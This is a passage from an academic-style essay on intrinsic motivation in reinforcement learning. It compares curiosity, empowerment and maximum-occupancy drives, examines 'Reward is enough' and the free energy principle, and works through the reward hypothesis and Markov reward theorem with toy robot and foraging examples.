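In 25 tasks with simulated bodies, where the agent could read the positions of its joints, many of the rewards led to policies as good as those of an agent that had trained on the task itself. Crafter, a simplified survival game in the style of Minecraft, was much harder. It has 22 achievements, some of which depend on others, such as making a stone pickaxe. When the agents had only images to go on, the best policy reached 51% of the task-trained agent's score, and many of the entropy and competency methods were no better than random exploration. (These scores belong to the second policy. They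 don't show how well the curious agent itself played.)

Curiosity methods were the strongest family overall, and simple versions often did at least as well as elaborate ones. Plain prediction error had an average gain of 17.7% across nine settings, compared with 12.8% for a version with specially trained features. But no single reward was best everywhere. An entropy method called Proto-RL averaged 25.8%, slightly more than the 23.8% for Never Give Up, the curiosity method that did best in Crafter.

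With Never Give Up, the agent explored Crafter for 5 million steps and then practised the task for 500,000. It scored 15.8, while an agent that practised for 500,000 steps without exploring first scored 5.9. Keller and colleagues calculate that the second agent would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. They count this as a sixfold saving, but it is a saving only in steps with a task reward. With exploration included, the curious agent took 5.5 million steps to learn what the other could have learned in about 3.1 million. Exploring first could still be worthwhile for someone with many tasks to teach in the same world, because the agent needs to explore it only once.

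Never Give Up is also a slightly awkward example of a single drive. It multiplies two measures of a situation's novelty, one relative to the recent past and one relative to the agent's whole life. One could reasonably call these two drives that the designer combined into one reward.

Language-model agents are even harder to classify. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) asks what a capable agent does when no reward, checking program or curriculum tells it which activities are worth pursuing. Earlier agents had more guidance. Voyager, which explores Minecraft, gets its tasks from a curriculum that a language model generates from the designers' prompt. The characters in *Generative Agents* follow daily routines based on identities and memories that researchers wrote. Even a language model given no instructions has learned from writing by people with all sorts of motives. If it builds a house in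 Minecraft, it may do so because people do, so its behaviour can't show what one drive would produce on its own. The same is true when engineers add a curiosity bonus to a language model's task reward.

### Empowerment

An agent that earns reward for learning eventually runs out of things to learn. Empowerment is a drive that doesn't depend on learning at all. It measures how much an agent's actions could affect what it later senses:

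$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;\, S_{t+n} \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $A$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, and $S_{t+n}$ is what the agent senses after them. The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits that the outcome reveals about the actions. The maximum is over every way the agent could choose its actions, $p(a)$, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not on what it does.

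In a deterministic world, an agent's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes it can reach. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, give the example of an agent that can move in four directions on an endless grid. Its empowerment over one step is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. In the corner of a room, two of the moves would hit a wall and leave the agent where it was, so it has three possible outcomes, or about 1.6 bits. A dead agent has only one possible outcome, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore has a reason to stay alive.

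Two televisions show how empowerment differs from curiosity. Suppose the first has a remote with one button, which switches to one of 1,024 channels at random. As in the noisy-TV problem, each press brings an average of 10 bits of surprise, even if the agent has a perfect model. The agent's empowerment is only about 1 bit, because it can control only whether the channel changes. The second television's remote has 1,024 buttons, one for each channel. Once the agent has learned the buttons, nothing surprises it, but its empowerment is 10 bits. An empowerment-seeking agent would leave the first television for the second, then stay next to the remote with no reason to press a button.

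Salge and colleagues think that aims as different as gaining money, leading a gang and staying healthy may have empowerment in common. They tested empowerment in a simulated world of blocks that an agent could rearrange. Agents with different bodies built different structures, each suited to what the agent's body could do. When there were hazards, an agent first secured its own survival and then made the world easier to move around in.

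Those agents had an exact model of how their actions would affect the world. When an agent lacks such a model, empowerment can discourage it from learning. Salge and colleagues point out that unexplored territory can look like noise to an agent that knows nothing about it. The agent may then stay away, even though exploring would make it more empowered in the long run. Curiosity is useful here because it attaches value to what the agent doesn't yet know.

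Empowerment cannot be computed exactly when there are too many action sequences to check. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate it with two policies. The first learns a set of skills, and a classifier predicts from each outcome which skill the agent was using. If the predictions are usually right, the skills lead to clearly different outcomes, so the classifier's success gives a lower bound on the empowerment of the starting point. The second policy receives this estimate as its reward and learns to go where it is high.

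A simulated ant with this drive walked to the middle of its arena, away from the walls. When Ji and colleagues counted only the position of a ball, the ant went to the ball instead and used its different skills to kick the ball in different directions. In Crafter, the agent gathered materials, made tools and fought off zombies. After a billion steps of training, it completed 7 or 8 of the 22 achievements per game, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier intrinsic method. Early in training, it also used plants and crafting tables to build what the researchers call a house, although each of their examples of such behaviour comes from a single training run.

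This doesn't necessarily conflict with the poor results of competency methods in Keller and colleagues' comparison, because the two tests of Crafter were very different. Ji and colleagues' agent received a list of symbols describing the game instead of images, and it trained for 200 times as many steps as Keller and colleagues' agents spent exploring. More importantly, Ji and colleagues helped the agent by counting only its inventory as something to have power over. If they had counted health and hunger, the agent could have gained empowerment from a skill that made it less healthy. Many of Crafter's achievements consist of collecting or making things, so seeking control over its inventory leads the agent toward them.

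The ranking of drives also depends on what one wants to explain. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) compares 20 policies, each trained on intrinsic reward alone for 50 million decisions, with the behaviour and neural activity of fruit flies. DIAYN, a method of learning skills, gave the best joint match. It rewards an agent when a classifier can identify the agent's current skill from its situation, and adds a reward for varied actions. So a drive that is good for building world models for later tasks needn't be the one that best describes a fly.

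### The maximum occupancy principle

An agent that wants only to keep its options open may never use them. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose a drive that rewards an agent for using them. According to their maximum occupancy principle, an agent tries to follow as many different paths of actions and situations as it can. It maximises

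$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\alpha\, H(A \mid s_t) + \beta\, H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\big)\right]$$

where $s$ is the starting situation. The first entropy, $H(A \mid s_t)$, measures how varied the agent's own actions are. The second, $H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)$, measures how unpredictable the next situation is once the agent has chosen its action. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each counts.

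In an empty, endless space, this agent behaves randomly, but if it can run out of energy, it has to plan. Suppose the curious robot had this drive instead, with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. It normally has four directions to choose from, which gives it an entropy of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ per step. Its battery will last five more steps, and the charger is five steps away in a straight line. If it keeps wandering, it earns 1.39 per step for five steps and nothing after that, for a discounted total of about 5.7. If it goes straight to the charger, it earns nothing for five steps because it has no choice about where to go. It can then wander again, and if it never runs low afterwards, the discounted total is about 8.2. The robot therefore goes to the charger, giving up its choice of direction for five steps so that it can keep choosing later.

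Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this in a building with a food source in each of its four rooms. Their agent went straight to the food when its energy was low and otherwise roamed through all four rooms. An agent whose reward was food spent most of its time next to one food source, and a random walker starved before it had seen much of the building.

In another test, a mouse had to get past a cat to reach its food. The mouse with the new drive often teased the cat into chasing it around an obstacle, then ran to the food. It circled the obstacle clockwise about as often as counterclockwise. A mouse that earned reward only for being alive used the same trick, but 90% of its circuits were clockwise.

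The researchers also gave an agent a pet that moved at random behind a fence. With $\beta = 0$, the agent left the fence open about half the time. With $\beta = 1$, it nearly always did, which gave the pet more freedom but left the agent less free to play with the lever. The researchers call this a basic form of altruism. However, the agent opened the fence because a roaming pet made its surroundings less predictable, and a noisy television would have served the same purpose. In a separate test, the same term in the formula attracted the agent to a room where its movements had random results. The agent spent less time there when it gave more weight to the future, since it couldn't count on reaching food from that room.

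This drive makes an agent livelier than curiosity or empowerment does. Given the remote with 1,024 buttons, an agent with $\beta = 0$ would press them at random forever, while a learning-progress agent would leave once it had learned them. In the four rooms, an empowerment-seeking agent moved back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. This second comparison is a little unfair, because the empowerment-seeking agent looked only five steps ahead, while the maximum occupancy agent considered its whole future.

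The maximum occupancy agent has no drive to gain information. For this agent, a situation keeps the same value however many times the agent visits it, as long as it offers the same choices. In the smaller tests, the agent had a model of how its environment worked from the start.

### How much does the drive contribute?

A single drive can produce varied behaviour that isn't necessarily useful. The curious Pong players produced impressive rallies, but neither was rewarded for winning points. A four-legged robot with the maximum occupancy drive learned to walk, jump and spin, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compare such behaviour to play. Whether it is useful depends on a standard outside the drive, such as a game score or success at later tasks. By such standards, drives without a task have done well where the problem was mostly moving around, but much worse where one achievement depends on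 a long series of others, as in Crafter.

The drive itself affects how an agent behaves, as shown by comparing agents that have the same body and world but different rewards. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared two agents controlling a cart that had to keep a pole from tipping more than 36 degrees. The agent rewarded for staying alive kept the pole nearly upright, which was safest, while the maximum occupancy agent swung it from side to side across most of the permitted range. In Crafter, Ji and colleagues found that a reward for survival produced only survival skills, while empowerment also led to crafting.

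But the same drive can produce very different behaviour in different worlds. An agent driven by prediction error got through 11 levels of Mario, while another did worse than random at *Atlantis*. Without a need for food, the maximum occupancy agent in its four rooms would have had no reason to go anywhere in particular. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes using harsher environments, which could correct some of a drive's failures. For example, an agent might have to give up a repetitive habit if it used up scarce resources. That would help engineers, but the improvement would be partly due to the environment.

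*Agent-centric learning* (2025) treats this dependence as a deeper problem. It argues that curiosity and similar drives reward an agent for learning about the world it is in, rather than for organising its knowledge in ways that would help it elsewhere. The Mario experiments show that, among agents with the same drive, how well learning transfers depends partly on the features they use. Agents trained on the first level did well on the second with either random or inverse dynamics features. On the third, which has a night-time colour scheme, only those with inverse dynamics features benefited from their earlier training.

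The choice of features can also make a drive go wrong. When Ji and colleagues counted all 42 variables describing the ant and its ball, the ant learned, under one version of their method, to make tiny movements that the classifier could tell apart. Its estimated empowerment was high even though it was doing nothing of interest. Counting only the ball's position solved the problem, but the researchers had decided that the ball mattered. An agent choosing for itself would need some reason to prefer controlling a ball to controlling the angle of its own knee, and its empowerment, measured in bits, doesn't provide one.

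## Can one drive supply all the other motives an agent needs?

An agent with one final aim usually needs several instrumental ones. Someone whose only final aim is to cross a desert will also want water, a map and a healthy camel. If every motive could arise in this way, the curious robot wouldn't need the other drives on Panksepp's list. It would charge its battery, keep away from stairwells and make friends because doing so helped it learn.

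### The argument of "Reward is enough"

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that all the abilities we associate with intelligence serve to maximise reward, so an agent doesn't need a separate goal for each one. Its main example is a squirrel that wants only to be less hungry. To do that, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them and remember where they are. It may also have to bluff about its hiding places so that others don't rob them.

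The argument has four premises:

1. One can understand an agent's behaviour as maximising a single reward.
2. In a complex world, getting a lot of that reward takes many different abilities.
3. This is true of almost any reward, so the choice of reward matters little.
4. An agent can acquire the abilities by trial and error.

It is hard to say which single reward a squirrel maximises. Silver and colleagues suggest satiation, but they also mention survival time, avoiding pain and reproductive success. A squirrel that only wanted to be less hungry would have no reason to mate. Reproductive success would cover mating and nearly everything else squirrels do, but a squirrel cannot measure it from moment to moment. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis so vague as to be almost meaningless, and says its defenders mostly point out that observed behaviour is consistent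 with it. This criticism seems fair in the squirrel's case.

*Reward is not enough* (2022) cites the economist Amartya Sen's criticism of the assumption that every rational act is self-interested. This criticism is less damaging, because an agent could earn reward for helping someone else.

Silver and colleagues also allow the reward to be a weighted combination of objectives. A squirrel whose brain added up hunger, fear and lust would fit their hypothesis just as well as one that was only ever hungry. So the hypothesis is about having one reward, as the summing robot does, and only the examples are about having one drive. (*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to the paper, argues that even a single summed reward is a mistake.)

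There is better evidence that maximizing a single reward can require many abilities. The program AlphaZero learned Go from a reward that was 0 until the end of each game, then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It discovered new openings and learned to play safe when it was ahead, although it received no direct reward for either.

But an agent can gain new abilities without gaining new motives. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. It might end up studying the tides, persuading people to help and founding a pebble company, but it would treat its employees well only as long as that brought in pebbles. This kind of motive may be all we want for looking after a battery. It is a poor substitute for affection, because a friend should still care about you when there is nothing to gain from it.

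The pebble collector is also supposed to show that almost any reward will do. But the example works because pebbles are scattered around the world and hard to collect in large numbers. An agent that gets a reward of 1 at every step, whatever it does, needs no abilities to earn it, and an agent rewarded for prediction error needs very few in a room with a noisy television. Whether a curious agent can earn its reward this easily depends on the formula for the reward and on the agent's environment.

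Silver and colleagues conjecture that an agent could learn the necessary abilities by trial and error, but they offer no guarantee about how much experience it would need. AlphaZero could lose any number of games while learning, whereas a squirrel that misjudges a hawk may be killed before it can learn from the mistake.

### When should a curious robot recharge?

Suppose the curious robot's battery is nearly flat. Going to the charger and recharging takes five steps, during which the robot learns nothing. Right beside the robot, workmen are taking a lift apart. Watching them would give it a reward of 1 now but drain the battery, and nobody would come to recharge it. The workmen will be gone by the time the robot has recharged, so recharging means giving up that reward.

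Let $L$ be the value, from the moment the robot has recharged, of everything it can still expect to learn. With a discount factor of 0.9, it should recharge only if

$$0.9^5 L > 1$$

Since $0.9^5$ is about 0.59, $L$ has to be more than about 1.7.

In a new building this is easily true. But suppose the robot faces the same choice every time its battery runs low, and $L$ is 8 the first time, then 4, 2 and 1. Discounted over five steps, these values are worth about 4.7, 2.4, 1.2 and 0.6. The robot goes to the charger the first three times. The fourth time, it watches the workmen until its battery dies, which is the right decision by the standard of its only drive.

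A more patient robot would keep recharging a little longer. With a discount factor of 0.99, $L$ needs to be only about 1.05. The robot could also keep its motive to recharge if the building kept changing. At the original discount factor, an endless supply of new things to learn worth 0.17 per step has a discounted value of 1.7, which is just about enough if we ignore the time lost to later recharges.

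The robot that would look after itself most reliably is the one with the worst version of curiosity, a reward for prediction error. It earns 3 per step from a noisy loudspeaker and has an $L$ of 30. It would keep recharging for as long as its hardware lasted, because recharging would let it keep earning reward from the noise.

Curiosity can sustain self-maintenance, but the motive fades as the world becomes known. Hunger doesn't fade this way, so a rat that knows every corner of its cage still eats. The game-playing agents that avoided dying because a restart was boring would keep that motive only while the rest of the game was more interesting than its opening.

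The same calculation makes the robot more reckless as it gets older and has less left to learn. Suppose peering down a stairwell would teach it something worth 1, but carries a 10% chance of a fall that would wreck it. If everything else it could learn is worth 20, the expected loss is 2, so it stays away. Once the rest is worth only 4, the expected loss drops to 0.4 and looking becomes worth the risk.

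Even this assumes that the robot knows the odds. It can't learn them by falling, because the first fall would destroy it. If it has never been down the stairwell, it may expect to learn a great deal there, so an unknown danger attracts it more than a familiar corridor. Silver and colleagues accept a version of this problem. They say that a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions, so such knowledge has to be innate.

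A designer could build in the knowledge that falling ends all learning. That would be a belief, so the robot would still have only one drive. This works for dangers the designer has thought of, provided the robot can work out what follows from the belief before it reaches the edge. The designer could instead make edges themselves unpleasant, but that would give the robot something like fear, which is a second drive.

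### Why the best reward may differ from the goal

A set of experiments by Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, shows when additions like this are useful. (Singh later co-wrote *Reward is enough*.) They distinguish an agent's reward from its fitness, which is a score for its whole life according to evolution or a designer. The optimal reward is whichever one leads the agent to the highest fitness, on average, over the environments it might be born into:

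$$r^* = \arg\max_r\, \mathbb{E}\left[F(h_r)\right]$$

Here $h_r$ is the history of an agent that learns from reward $r$, and $F$ is the fitness of that history. One might expect fitness itself to be the best reward.

In the first experiment, the agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness whenever it ate. Drinking earned no fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty, and after drinking it had a 0.1 probability of becoming thirsty again at each step. Singh and colleagues ran agents for lifetimes of 75,000 steps with 3,240 different reward functions, each of which assigned a value to every combination of hunger and thirst.

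Many of these rewards beat the best one based on fitness alone, and all that did so penalised thirst. The best reward gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't, so the penalty for thirst was 0.04. Larger penalties could do harm because the agent spent so much effort avoiding thirst that it didn't eat often enough. The agent had to learn where the food and water were, since their positions changed from one life to the next, but the reward could reflect the importance of water because that was the same in every life.

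The second experiment put food in two boxes. The agent had to open a closed box and eat on the very next step, before the food escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did in that time could raise its fitness. The best of more than 54,000 reward functions still favoured opening boxes. It gave a hungry agent −0.01 when one box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. The agent therefore learned to open boxes before any food appeared, whereas an agent rewarded only for fitness had to start learning once it did.

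These results depend on the agents having limited time to learn. The learning algorithm in the experiments eventually finds the best policy for any reward, so with endless time, an agent rewarded only for food could learn that water was worth fetching. Adding thirst helps because the agent has only a short life in which to learn this. Every real agent has limited time too, although one that could plan well from the start might need less help from its reward.

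The researchers also chose which variables the rewards could depend on, so the search could not have found a reward for learning progress, for example. The reward it found in the second experiment produces behaviour that looks like play, but it rewards half-open boxes and never fades, however well the agent knows them. It also gave the agent up to 0.5 for having eaten. The experimenter's single aim in these experiments is fitness, and the agent does better at it with several concerns of its own.

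### Does one quantity underlie every motive?

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a principle that would put the unity back inside the agent. According to the free energy principle, everything that living things do, including perceiving, learning and acting, reduces a single quantity. Free energy is the surprise of what the agent senses plus a measure of how badly it has interpreted it:

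$$F = -\log_2 p(x) + \sum_z q(z)\log_2\frac{q(z)}{p(z \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is what the agent senses, $z$ is a possible cause, $q(z)$ is the agent's current guess about the causes, and $p(z \mid x)$ is what it ought to conclude from $x$ given its model of the world. The sum is never negative, so free energy is never less than the surprise. An agent can shrink the sum through perception, by improving its guess, and can reduce the surprise through action, by changing what it senses.

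Minimising surprise is almost the reverse of seeking a curiosity reward based on prediction error, which draws a robot to the noisy television. A robot that minimises surprise should find the darkest, quietest place it can and stay there. People and animals don't behave that way, an objection critics call the dark-room problem.

Hunger gives an agent that only wants its predictions to be right no obvious reason to leave a dark room. Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem*, use a point from the philosopher Colin Klein to answer the objection that anybody in the room would get hungry and leave. Klein's point is that hunger in a dark room is highly predictable, because it gets steadily worse until the person dies.

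In a 2012 dialogue, Friston, Thornton and Clark discuss a better reply, which is that surprise depends on the agent's model. A creature whose model predicts bright, changing surroundings will find a dark room surprising. Animals that live in caves have different models. The model can include innate expectations about the body, and *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives aversion to dehydration as an example.

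Suppose a robot's model gives a low battery a probability of 0.01. In a cupboard, its camera image never changes and has a surprise of 0. But once the battery is low, the gauge has a surprise of $-\log_2 0.01$, or about 6.6 bits, at every step. Outside, the images have a surprise of 3 bits per step, but there is a charger. After a few steps of higher surprise on the way to the charger, the robot has less surprise per step than it would in the cupboard. If its model gave a low battery a probability of 0.99, it would stay in the cupboard.

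This solves the dark-room problem, but the expectation is now doing the work of a drive. A designer could get the same behaviour by giving the robot a reward of $\log_2 p(x)$, which is about −6.6 for a low battery and almost 0 for a full one. If the robot also expects to have enough water, and its model treats charge $b$ and water $w$ as independent, the surprises add up:

$$-\log_2 p(b, w) = -\log_2 p(b) - \log_2 p(w)$$

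This works the same way as the summing robot. If low water has a probability of 0.001, its surprise is about 10 bits, so thirst counts for more than hunger. Under the principle, the agent's several needs become several expectations, and their weights become degrees of confidence. This is presumably how someone like Mark Solms can accept both the principle and a long list of separate drives.

Sun and Firestone object that when a prediction is wrong, an agent can change either the world or the prediction, and changing the prediction is often easier. It is then unclear why a thirsty agent should drink when it could just start predicting thirst. Some predictions may be impossible to revise, but people on a religious fast or a hunger strike do seem to revise their predictions about what they will do when they are hungry.

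Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that predictions differ in precision, which is roughly how much confidence the brain gives them. Predictions about the body's needs have high precision from birth, though a hunger striker's convictions can temporarily have even more. *Controlled Optimism* draws no essential distinction between a desire and a prediction, and describes how one can turn into the other. A girl's view of herself as brilliant at maths is something like a goal. If she discovers she isn't that good and lowers her expectations, her view of herself becomes more like a belief.

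They also call these predictions optimistic. In a second letter, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone object that a prediction is optimistic only if it matches what the agent wants. Expecting a day of solitary meditation is optimistic for a hermit but pessimistic for somebody who was hoping for a feast. So calling predictions optimistic reintroduces desires under another name. Pessimistic predictions are also a problem. A person who expects to drink too much at a party may ask friends to stop her, although drinking too much would make her prediction come true. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, which defends the free energy approach, also argues that "optimism" is the wrong word, since an agent that expected to sit in the dark would fulfil its expectations by doing so.

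Another defence is that an agent minimising surprise over a long period should explore now so that it can predict better later, as Seth, Millidge and colleagues point out in *Curious Inferences*. In their version, the agent minimises expected free energy, which has an instrumental part, for fulfilling its existing expectations, and an epistemic part, for gaining information, so the mathematics includes both needs and curiosity. According to *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, an agent without preferences only has to make its model fit the world, so removing the needs leaves something fairly close to the curious robot.

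Explaining exploration by its later benefits has the same weakness as explaining recharging by its benefits for learning. Sun and Firestone mention a terminally ill patient who finally takes the trip of a lifetime, with little time left for any later benefit. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain the details of riding rollercoasters or reading poetry. They regard the principle as a framework for producing testable hypotheses, not as a testable hypothesis itself.

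Reducing surprise may also take too long. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, observes that correcting a model error by error takes time, and that an answer in the long run is no use when a lion is approaching. This is a stronger objection to some theories of how brains reduce surprise than to the principle itself. But Klein had already argued, in *What do predictive coders want?*, that the principle might avoid the dark room problem only by becoming a highly idealised model that isn't literally true of anything.

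Silver and colleagues reject surprise minimisation for another reason, which is that it can't be directed towards a wide range of goals. That is true if the agent's expectations are fixed. A designer who can choose them freely can direct the agent towards almost any goal, but then the choice of expectations explains nearly all of the agent's behaviour.

In the dialogue, Friston says the expectations come from evolution, which selects the models that best fit their environments and so minimises free energy on a larger scale. He acknowledges that this is a tautology like "the fittest survive", but he thinks the account of how creatures manage it is informative. Clark isn't convinced that every important feature of a mind reflects the principle, since accidents of history matter too. Either way, as in Singh and colleagues' experiments, there may be a single standard for selecting agents, but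 the selected agents still have many needs.

### Does motivation require conflict?

All this assumes that an agent with one drive would at least be motivated. Some philosophers have thought that wanting something involves being able to want something else more, or to want not to want it.

Plato argues in the *Republic* that the soul has parts. The same thing, he says, can't do opposite things at the same time, in the same respect and towards the same object. Yet a thirsty man can be drawn to drink and hold himself back. So one part of him, appetite, must be pulling towards the water while another, reason, pulls away. Plato adds a third part, spirit, with the story of Leontius, who wanted to look at some corpses by the executioner's wall and was disgusted with himself for wanting to. In the end he ran up to them, cursing his own eyes. (He would have had the same trouble at Carruthers's car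 accident.)

If the argument works, it shows that this kind of conflict requires parts, but not that motivation requires conflict. A creature with thirst and no other drive would simply drink, and it would be strange to say that it had no motive. The argument also leaves out some apparent conflicts. A man who refuses water because he thinks it is poisoned may want only to stay alive, in which case one drive and two beliefs explain his refusal. To find a second part of the soul in him, Plato has to insist that thirst is a desire for drink as such, whether or not the drink is good.

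Joseph Butler, a bishop, gave a different reason for thinking that one motive isn't enough. His *Fifteen Sermons* (1726) distinguishes self-love, the general desire for one's own happiness, from particular passions such as hunger, curiosity about something or affection for a friend. He argues that happiness consists in getting the objects of these passions. A man with self-love and no other desires would want to be happy but have nothing to pursue or enjoy.

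This is a good argument against any drive that amounts to "satisfy your drives". It applies to minimising surprise, which gives an agent no reason to leave the cupboard until it expects something in particular. It also applies in part to empowerment, which gives an agent no reason to use its options. But it doesn't apply to curiosity, because curiosity is about things outside the agent. The curious robot can want to know what is in the next room without having another desire first.

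The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that being a person depends on how an agent relates to its own desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he describes two drug addicts. One hates his addiction and wants his desire to stop taking the drug to win. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have conflicting desires too, but he doesn't care which of them moves him to act. Frankfurt counts animals and very young children as wantons, so in his view an agent can have motives without being a person.

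Curiosity alone could give a robot a reason to disapprove of some of its own curiosity, so the robot might not be a wanton, even though it looks like one. A robot that earns reward for learning progress might discover that it keeps mistaking noise for progress, which wastes time it could spend learning. It would then have a reason to want to be less interested in noise. But it couldn't want to be less curious for the sake of a friend, because it cares about friends only as a source of things to learn.

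An agent with one drive can also have conflicting aims. The robot beside the lift can't both watch the workmen and save its battery for later discoveries, and curiosity motivates both. If all learning counts the same, though, this conflict is rather shallow. The robot compares how much it would learn from each option and picks the larger amount, and the discoveries it makes fully compensate for the ones it misses. By contrast, when a hungry animal explores instead of eating, its discoveries don't reduce its hunger.

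Specific curiosity deepens the conflict because questions aren't interchangeable. A reader who has time to finish only one of two detective novels can find out who committed the murder in that one, but however satisfying the answer is, she still won't know who the murderer is in the other.

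## Can every set of goals be written as one scalar reward?

A robot that has to choose between water and an unexplored room must compare them, and reinforcement learning normally assumes that both can be valued on a single numerical scale. The best-known version of this assumption is the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton, who designed the Dyna-Q+ agent that keeps checking familiar places, stated in 2004. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward.

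The hypothesis is about adding up values, not how many drives an agent has. The summing robot, with its hunger, thirst and curiosity, fits it as well as the curious robot does. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If Sutton is right, a single reward can capture whatever balance of the three the taxi company wants. If he is wrong, there are goals the summing robot can't have, whatever weights its designer chooses.

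### The Markov reward theorem

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals fit the hypothesis. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. Since an agent can rarely be sure what will happen, the preferences also cover lotteries, which give different histories with different probabilities. A goal fits if its preferences satisfy five axioms:

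- *Completeness*. Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. Someone who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana satisfies this axiom, but someone with no view about how they compare does not.
- *Transitivity*. Preferences can't go round in a circle, as they did for the robot with the kitchen, the hall and the laboratory.
- *Independence*. Suppose you prefer an apple to a banana. One coin gives you an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and another gives you a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. You should prefer the first coin, since the chocolate is the same either way.
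- *Continuity*. Suppose a robot would rather explore the attic than wait in the hall, and would rather wait than fall down the stairs. There must then be some chance of a fall, perhaps one in a million, at which it is indifferent between waiting and trying for the attic.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*. Suppose the robot prefers the attic to the cellar, and has to cross the hall before going to either. Crossing the hall first may shrink the difference in value between the two, but it can't enlarge or reverse it. A robot that always wanted whichever room it hadn't just visited would break this axiom.

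The first four axioms come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Together they guarantee that every history has a utility $u$, and that the agent prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. The fifth is new. If $t \cdot A$ means the experience $t$ followed by the history $A$, it requires that

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

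where $\gamma(t)$ is between 0 and 1. Now let $B$ be the empty history, in which nothing happens, and set its utility to 0. The equation becomes

$$u(t \cdot A) = u(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$$

If we call $u(t)$ the reward for $t$, the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. Expanding the utility of the rest repeatedly in the same way gives a discounted sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, that the preferences produced by any such reward satisfy all five axioms.

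Such a reward is *Markov*, meaning it depends only on the agent's latest experience. The fifth axiom makes this possible. With only the first four, a designer could still reward each step by the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far, but calculating that amount might require a record of everything the agent has experienced.

The theorem doesn't show that all goals satisfy the axioms, so it neither confirms nor refutes Sutton's hypothesis. Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people's choices break the axioms. Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of somebody pursuing it. That is true, but the goals themselves may break the axioms too. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent could learn to get much of the reward. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for constructing the reward, but somebody must first supply the preferences.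 The taxi company, for example, would have to decide how many minutes of delay are worth a given reduction in crash risk.

### Food and safety

Some ordinary goals break the axioms. Suppose an animal can forage boldly, which brings 10 units of food and a safety score of −1, or carefully, which brings no food and a safety score of +1. It wants as much food as possible, as long as its average safety score doesn't fall below 0.

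If the animal is bold with probability $p$, its average food is $10p$ and its average safety is $1 - 2p$. It stays within its limit if $p$ is at most 1/2. Since food increases with $p$, the best plan is to be bold half the time, which gives an average of 5 units of food and a safety of 0.

Suppose a designer wants to produce this behaviour with a scalar reward of food plus $w$ times safety. Being bold earns $10 - w$ and being careful earns $w$, so the average reward is

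$$p(10 - w) + (1 - p)w = w + (10 - 2w)\,p$$

If $w$ is below 5, this rises with $p$, so the animal should always be bold. If $w$ is above 5, it should always be careful. If $w$ is exactly 5, every mixture earns 5, so the half-and-half plan is optimal, but so is always being bold, which breaks the safety limit. Therefore no value of $w$ makes the half-and-half plan the only optimal one.

If being bold earns $b$ and being careful earns $c$, a mixture of the two earns a weighted average of $b$ and $c$, so no choice of rewards can make the mixture earn more than the better action alone.

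The goal violates independence. The animal prefers being careful to being bold, because being bold breaks the limit. But suppose a fair coin makes it careful on heads and lets it choose on tails. Choosing to be bold on tails gives it 5 units of food on average and keeps it within the limit, while being careful gives it none. It now prefers being bold, even though the result on heads is the same whichever it chooses.

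The goal also breaks continuity. The animal likes the half-and-half plan best, always being careful second, and always being bold least. But mixing even a little of the bold plan into the half-and-half plan exceeds the limit, so no mixture of the two is exactly as good as always being careful.

Bowling and colleagues work through a similar case and accept that goals with constraints can violate both axioms. Csaba Szepesvári, a reinforcement learning researcher, had raised such goals as a challenge to the hypothesis in 2020.

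### Which rules for combining values fail?

A safety limit is only one way to combine two values. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a single reward can rank every policy in the same order as a rule for combining several rewards only if that rule is a weighted sum.

Except in trivial cases, no scalar reward can represent the rule "maximise whichever value is lowest". Suppose one policy earns 10 for food and 0 for water, and another earns 0 for food and 10 for water. Both score 0 by this rule, but a coin toss between them earns 5 for each on average, so it scores 5. This violates independence, which doesn't allow a coin toss between two equally good options to be better than either.

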